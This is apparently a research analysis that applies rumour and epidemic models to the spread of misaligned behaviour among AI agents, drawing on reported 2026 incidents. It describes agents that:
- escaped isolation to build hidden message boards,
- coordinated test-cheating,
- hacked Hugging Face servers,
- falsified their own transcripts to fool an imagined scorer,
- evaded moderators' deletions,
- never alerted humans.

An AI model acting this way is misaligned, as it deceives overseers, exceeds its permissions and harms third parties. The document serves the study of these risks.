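One document in a DeepSeek run directly affected 14 assistants over 41 steps, long after its author had last worked on it. Those 14 and the cases that followed from them made up 22 of the run's 30 affected assistants. A document that stays in use therefore behaves much like a shared board. In another run, the spread from one starting point paused for 23 steps and then resumed.

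The number of affected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two steps, whereas the AgentWorm projection has exponential growth at first. Assistants seldom came across affected documents. In the smaller groups, only 18 to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read carried the content, but when they did read it, they adopted it 69 to 100% of the time. The weakest part of the AgentWorm projection may therefore be its assumption of five contacts per cycle, which nobody measured.

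### Predictions from three and six agents

Two other forecasts do compare network shapes, but with very few agents. Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, had three agents judge one another's answers and measured how far each shifted towards the reasoning style its judge preferred. All three ran on the same DeepSeek model, and Liu repeated most measurements two to four times. One agent's influence on another ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no shift.

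For a chain, Liu multiplied the influences along three links and got about 0.013, so the criterion predicts that a preference fades. For a fully connected network, Liu put the influences into a matrix with ones on the diagonal and found a largest eigenvalue of 1.39. Since this is above 1, the criterion predicts a cascade.

The contrast follows largely from how Liu defined the matrix. With ones on the diagonal, any positive influence between connected agents pushes the eigenvalue above 1, as Liu acknowledges. Without them, the eigenvalue is 0.39, which in an epidemic model would mean the spread dies out. Liu also replaced the judges with coin flips and still measured an average influence of 0.134. Three agents with that influence on one another would have an eigenvalue of 1.27, so the criterion would predict a cascade from chance alone. In the actual test with all agents connected to one another,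 the diversity of reasoning styles fell by only 0.02 on a scale that runs to 1.61.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) estimates reproduction numbers for false claims among six agents running a mixture of three models. Without defences, the figure was 0.86 on a ring, 1.13 on a fully connected network and 1.21 on a scale-free one. False claims reached an average of 2.1, 4.8 and 5.6 of the six agents, respectively.

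Six agents cannot form a meaningful power law, so this result is weak evidence that hubs increase the spread. The reproduction number is the sum of adoption probabilities over all links divided by the number of agents, which gives hubs no extra weight. A fully connected network has the most links, so the scale-free network can have a higher reproduction number only if its average adoption probability per link is higher. Jamshidi's formula for that probability includes a term for network structure, so the effect of hubs may be partly built into the model.

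### What stifling would change

None of these forecasts lets an agent stop because it finds that others already know.

| Forecast | Network | How agents stop |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Random pairs | They lose the content at a fixed rate |
| Wu and colleagues | Any, through the matrix K | They recover or get reset at a fixed rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Even, five contacts each | Operators clean a fixed share per cycle |
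| Niu and colleagues | Any | They correct themselves at a fixed rate |
| Jamshidi | Six agents, three shapes | No stopping rule without the defence |
| Liu | Three agents, chain or full | No stopping rule |

Niu and colleagues come closest to using a rumour model, since they cite the rumour model of Nekovee and colleagues and include agents that reject a claim. But in their model, an agent corrects itself at the same rate no matter how many other agents hold the claim.

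Stifling can be added to the AgentWorm projection. Let c now be the rate at which operators clean agents, and suppose they clean spreaders and stiflers alike, turning both back into ignorants. At the steady level, each spreader must recruit new spreaders exactly as fast as spreaders stop:

λk · i = αk · (1 − i) + c

The share of affected agents is then

1 − i = λ/(λ + α) · (1 − c/(λk)).

The second factor is the forecast without stifling, so stifling multiplies that forecast by λ/(λ + α). In the closest published model, from *Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models*, stiflers become ignorant again but spreaders do not.

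The last row of the next table shows a single outbreak in which no agent becomes clean again, calculated with the earlier formula that covers both stifling and forgetting.

| Forecast | No stifling | α = 0.1λ | α = λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorm, least susceptible model, 5% cleaned per cycle | 95% | 87% | 48% |
| AgentWorm, most susceptible model, 5% cleaned per cycle | 97% | 88% | 48% |
| AgentWorm, least susceptible model, 50% cleaned per cycle | 37% | 34% | 18% |
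| Single outbreak with R₀ = 2 | 80% | 74% | 45% |

In *Agent Smith*'s case without recovery, stifling at α = λ would cut the final reach from all one million agents to about 797,000. Early growth would be the same in all these cases, so an operator could not tell from the first few cycles whether an outbreak would eventually reach 95% or 48% of agents.

Stifling also lowers the peak share of agents spreading at the same time, as *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models* (2025) shows for Daley and Kendall's model. In Maki and Thompson's equations without clean-up, the peak is 76% if α is a tenth of λ and 31% if the two are equal.

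Leaving out stifling is probably a fair approximation for self-spreading attacks, because the content includes an instruction to keep passing it on and a carrier often cannot see who already has it. The approximation is less accurate for a shortcut that agents choose to share on a board, where they can see how many others have already posted it. A forecast that treats such a shortcut like an attack may overstate its final reach by a factor of two, or more if agents stop readily.

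## Observed incidents and the real shape of agent networks

In the experiments and forecasts, researchers decided in advance which agents could reach each other. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found ways to reach one another on OpenAI's internal systems and on a public wiki. They communicated through shared boards instead of fixed links, so the earlier board calculation describes the spread better than the equations for networks with hubs do.

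### How the July board grew

In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to work alone. But they all fetched software from the same internal store, where each could see entries the others left. At around 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent stuck on its task started a message board there, and soon used it to ask whether anyone had an idea.

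Greenblatt, with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, reconstructed what followed. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

This early growth doesn't look like a rumour's. Over the first three hours, the number of agents posting doubled about every half hour on average. Over the next three, it grew so slowly that doubling would have taken nearly six hours. A rumour shouldn't slow down that early, because 76 agents are only 6% of those that eventually took part.

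The formula for a shared board gives a curve of the right shape, with newcomers arriving fastest at the start and then more and more slowly. A pool of 94 agents, each finding the board at an average rate of 0.28 an hour, would produce both figures. Fitting two unknowns to two data points can't confirm the formula by itself, but the result suggests that the board soon attracted most of the agents then searching the store. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. The standard rumour model can't represent this growth because it assumes a fixed population.

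Cryptographic signing, the innovation on the board with the best record of timing, also spread steadily. Agents began signing their messages on the morning of 13 July, after one had accidentally posted under another's name. The first public key appeared at 07:33. Eight agents had posted keys after an hour and 17 after two hours, and the 19th and last of the day posted one at 09:50. Nobody has established how many agents were still running that morning, so the spread may have ended because no agents were left to adopt the practice.

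### A shortcut that agents knew but hesitated to use

Within an hour of the board's first message, one agent posted that agents could probably work out the expected answer to any task without doing it. Another agent later confirmed this for its own task.

Most agents on the board nevertheless thought the shortcut was useless by itself. They had read the paper describing the test and believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained this way. Some warned newcomers not to look at the answer to their own task because they thought seeing it would disqualify them. In fact, OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the answer.

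Hearing of the shortcut and adopting it were therefore separate steps. The investigators did not closely examine the agents' final submissions, so the number that used the shortcut is unknown. Projects for deceiving the imagined scorer did spread. One led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where the agents hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

### How the attack spread

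Early on 11 July, one agent extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, and a second agent did the same and posted instructions. About 20% of the agents on the board were then involved in the attack. Participation rose quickly from around 06:00, hundreds more agents switched to the attack around noon, and by 16:00 the attack made up most of the board's traffic. These waves came as agents reported progress, which suggests that demonstrated success persuaded agents more than the original idea had. About 700 agents eventually took part.

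Whether 700 is a large or a small share depends on the population.

| Population | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | 3.5% if there were 20,000 |
| Agents that took part in the board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents active during the attack that had been on the board for at least four hours before it | 533 | Over 90% |

It is a coincidence that the middle figure, 58%, is very close to the 0.592 that the mean-field equations give for a scale-free network when λ = α. The equations predict the share of members who hear a rumour, while the 58% is the share of the board's participants that joined one activity. Greenblatt and the METR staff counted participants, not exposures, and the 1,200 presumably include agents whose runs ended before the attack began.

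The last row of the table shows how much this matters. If over 90% of the 533 agents joined, they supplied 480 to 533 of the attackers. The other 170 to 220 came from the remaining participants, about 670 in all, of whom only 25 to 33% joined. The 58% therefore averages two groups with very different opportunities to join.

The investigators also had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail. If the labels are right, three quarters of these agents joined without an assignment from another agent, as we would expect if most of them had learned of the attack by reading the board.

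Another behaviour reached far fewer agents on the same board. On the afternoon of 9 July, an agent published a way to falsify parts of its own transcript. At least 30 agents had used it or something similar by the end of that day, and at least 96, or about 7% of those studied, by the end of 13 July. Three other agents seem to have discovered such a technique earlier, but their methods did not spread widely, possibly because they did not post a ready-to-use package with instructions.

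Both behaviours spread among largely the same agents on largely the same board, so the network's shape can't explain why one reached 58% and the other 7%. The falsification technique was riskier to use, because a mistake could end the agent's run, and only some agents had an immediate use for it. A forecast that assigned one spreading rate to the whole board would have been badly wrong about at least one of the two behaviours.

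### Refusals and objections

Few agents refused to take part. The investigators describe one that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. A colleague vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the agent obeyed.

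Up to 53 of the 533 longer-standing agents did not join the attack, but some of them may have been busy with other projects rather than refusing. Many of those that joined noted that the attack went beyond their task. One explained why it would go on anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

In this case, as in the experiments on endorsement, other agents' behaviour was a reason to adopt it. If an agent joins in only after seeing five peers do something, a rumour passed from one agent to the next may never convince it, but a single look at a busy board can show it hundreds of peers doing it.

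No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it, and none of them tried.

Practical warnings had more effect than ethical doubts. On 9 July, an agent volunteered for a risky experiment on its own run and then fell silent. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat it, and agents became much more careful about similar experiments. A warning could therefore spread over the same board as the misaligned behaviour, but this one protected the agents' own project.

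Riskier requests also took more persuasion. Some agents acted as recruiters and asked others with little time left to use it for experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks. One agent agreed, then tried to delay by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its own task was already lost and that the result would help hundreds. The first agent seems to have given in. Most agents joined the attack on Hugging Face without any such pressure. This difference is another sign that the number of contacts needed depends on how much the agent stands to lose.

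### What the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Their agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded both how the behaviour arose in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nearly all their data come from 7 July or later. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but the investigators state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

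The investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. Where they could test these estimates, the typical error was 12 seconds, but a few were off by hours.

The investigators also left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies made up about 5% of the agents involved. The other 95% ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not question. Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that they don't believe GPT-5.6 Sol deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

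The selection of transcripts is a bigger problem for measuring spread. OpenAI found most of them by searching for agents that had come into contact with the board. This gives good coverage of the board. In a random sample of 100 messages, the investigators could trace 99 to an agent in their data. But agents that never saw the board are missing, so we can't compare their behaviour with that of the agents that did.

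### Common causes and independent discovery

Without that comparison, some of what looks like contagion may come from agents reacting to the same circumstances. OpenAI's technical report on the incident identifies one such circumstance. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and many of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Even before reading any messages, agents with unsolved tasks had the same reason to look for a way to cheat.

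The agents also had similar habits, as we would expect of correlated copies. OpenAI found that some agents had learned during training to leave messages for one another in places not meant for communication, and that training then reinforced this. The first such message in the store dates from 12 May. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages, but agents built new boards within two days. The internal research model had been in training while an earlier board existed, so the habit remained after the messages were gone.

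Rumour models leave out transmission through training, which could give thousands of copies of a model the same inclination at once, including copies that have never exchanged a message.

Several of the agents' inventions also had more than one origin:

- **The board.** Other agents had set up a different board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder did not know about it.
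- **Mailboxes.** On 9 July, an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody did. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The first clear case of copying that the investigators found came some eight hours after that.
- **Falsified transcripts.** At least four agents seem to have found a technique separately.

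In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) expects more capable agents to create their own communication systems increasingly often. If so, forecasts that start from a single seed will become less realistic.

The growth curve alone can't show how much of the spread was contagion. Suppose agents read about a shortcut on a board at an average rate of ρ an hour and discover it by themselves at a rate of μ an hour. After t hours, the share that knows it is

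1 − exp(−(ρ + μ)t).

A rate of 0.28 an hour could come entirely from agents picking up the behaviour by reading, entirely from agents discovering it independently, or from any mixture of the two. To separate them, researchers need to know what each agent had read before it acted.

The evidence from the attack on Hugging Face points to contagion. Agents read the posted instructions, repeated the steps and reported back, and participation rose after the posts. The common causes had made many agents ready to join, and the posts on the board then led them to join within hours of one another. Common causes probably matter more than contagion for the original tendency to cheat.

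### A second board on a public wiki

Agents had built another board in public several weeks earlier. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and colleagues describe it in Collusion Wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published in September 2026. They found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on a German wiki that people had edited only 20 times in ten years. The agents were answering timed questions that required looking things up online. They could read the internet but had no permission to write to it. The researchers believe these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

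The first successful post appeared on 24 May, and for about three weeks agents mainly left lists of useful links. On 16 June, they began to address one another directly and to cooperate on cheating, and activity jumped. The software developer Simon Willison puts the number of edits in the following week at about 13,000. That is roughly 1,900 a day, compared with at most about 220 before. The change in how agents used the wiki may have caused the jump, or OpenAI may have started a large new batch of agents, and the public edit history doesn't show which.

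Agents could quickly take up something useful that another agent had posted. On 20 June, one agent posted a way around a restriction, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. A single post can therefore be enough to pass a workaround to another agent, but one striking case is weak evidence of what usually happens.

According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the posts came from agents with 3,700 different self-given names. That is about five posts per name, compared with more than fifty messages per agent on the July board. But one agent can use several names, and the wiki wouldn't show whether an agent had read an answer there and used it without posting. The number of agents that adopted the cheat could therefore be much higher or lower than 3,700.

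The episode also shows how hard it can be to remove a shortcut by deleting it. On 19 June, an agent noticed that a human moderator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup copy whose name began with ZZZ so that it would survive longer. Agents stopped editing abruptly on 22 June, the day after addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki, and returned only briefly on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened. If so, the editing ended because the agents were stopped, after deleting their pages had failed to end it.

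### Why the agents stopped

Messages per hour reached their July peak on the 11th, when the number of active agents was also highest. Around 01:30 the next morning, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. All eleven agents that the investigators' AI model ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped by then or soon after. Traffic on the board fell sharply.

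This ending looks like forgetting, where a spreader stops without any contact. Under stifling, agents should have posted less as more of them learned of the attack, but the attack's share of the traffic grew until most agents on the board were involved. The ending differs from forgetting in the equations because a single event removed many spreaders at once, rather than spreaders stopping one by one at a constant rate δ.

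The evidence against stifling is weaker for individual pieces of news. Agents kept posting, but often about something new, so they may have stopped repeating any one discovery as it became widely known. One coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and agents developed signals to tell one another to hold off. These signals concerned repeated work more than repeated messages, but they show that agents could notice duplication and object to it, which stifling requires.

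The July data might supply the missing measurement of α. The investigators built a partial database that matches messages with the agents that wrote and read them. Someone with access to it could count how many posts about a particular technique each agent had already seen, then check whether agents that had seen more were less likely to post about it again. The wiki's public history would not be enough, because it does not show which agents read what.

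The text also stayed on the board after the agents that wrote it were gone. After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and learned from what the first group had left behind how to sign messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found and used material that earlier agents had stored. Spread on a board can therefore restart whenever a new reader arrives, even after the last spreader has stopped.

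### Whether these networks are scale-free

OpenAI had meant to isolate every one of the July agents, so a forecast based on that design would have put the reproduction number at zero. But the agents found and used an unplanned path like the one Wu and colleagues had demonstrated between containers. They also used several others, including labels attached to stored files, invented page names and datasets on Hugging Face.

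The board connected the agents almost evenly, since any of the 1,200 could read what any other had written. In practice, no agent could read everything, so a message open to all of them could still have few readers. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level entries alone came to 14 megabytes, or about 14 million characters. One agent gave that size as its reason for creating a mailbox.

Hubs did emerge in the exchange of orders. About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the founder arrived and took over the founder's notes. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received an assignment that came from it, directly or through other agents. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

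Signed messages were also unevenly distributed. The 19 signing agents sent 429 of them by the end of 13 July. The busiest agent sent 90, the five busiest sent 61%, and three agents sent one each. But these figures measure activity rather than degree, which is the number of different agents an agent is linked to. Nineteen agents are also too few to reveal a power law.

A proper test would count each agent's partners. If 1,200 agents had six links each on average and their network followed Barabási and Albert's growth rule, about 92 would have at least 12 links, 24 would have at least 24, and 6 would have at least 48. Each doubling of the threshold would leave about a quarter as many agents. Greenblatt gives no such count for the July board. Even a perfect power law would not be enough for the theory's prediction to apply, because the reduction in reach also requires hubs to stop spreading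 the rumour when they meet agents that already know it. The July coordinators kept assigning work, in most cases until their runs ended.

Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, raises a similar problem. Researchers can draw a link whenever one agent comments on another's post, and popular posters then look like hubs. But Holtz found that most comments received no reply, so most of these links carry messages in only one direction. An agent that reads a post without commenting gets no link, though it may have learned everything in the post. The spread of a shortcut depends on who reads what, which the degree distribution of comments doesn't measure.

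None of these networks has been shown to be scale-free in the sense the theory requires. The clearest inequality is between boards rather than agents. OpenAI estimates that the main July board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the store, although several other boards existed. Among public sites, the German wiki received most of 18,000 posts, while Fortune (2026) reports close to 30 edits on a high school teacher's chemistry wiki. Agents may prefer the board where most others already are, much as newcomers in the growth rule tend to link to well-connected members. A popular board would then be a hub that never becomes a stifler.
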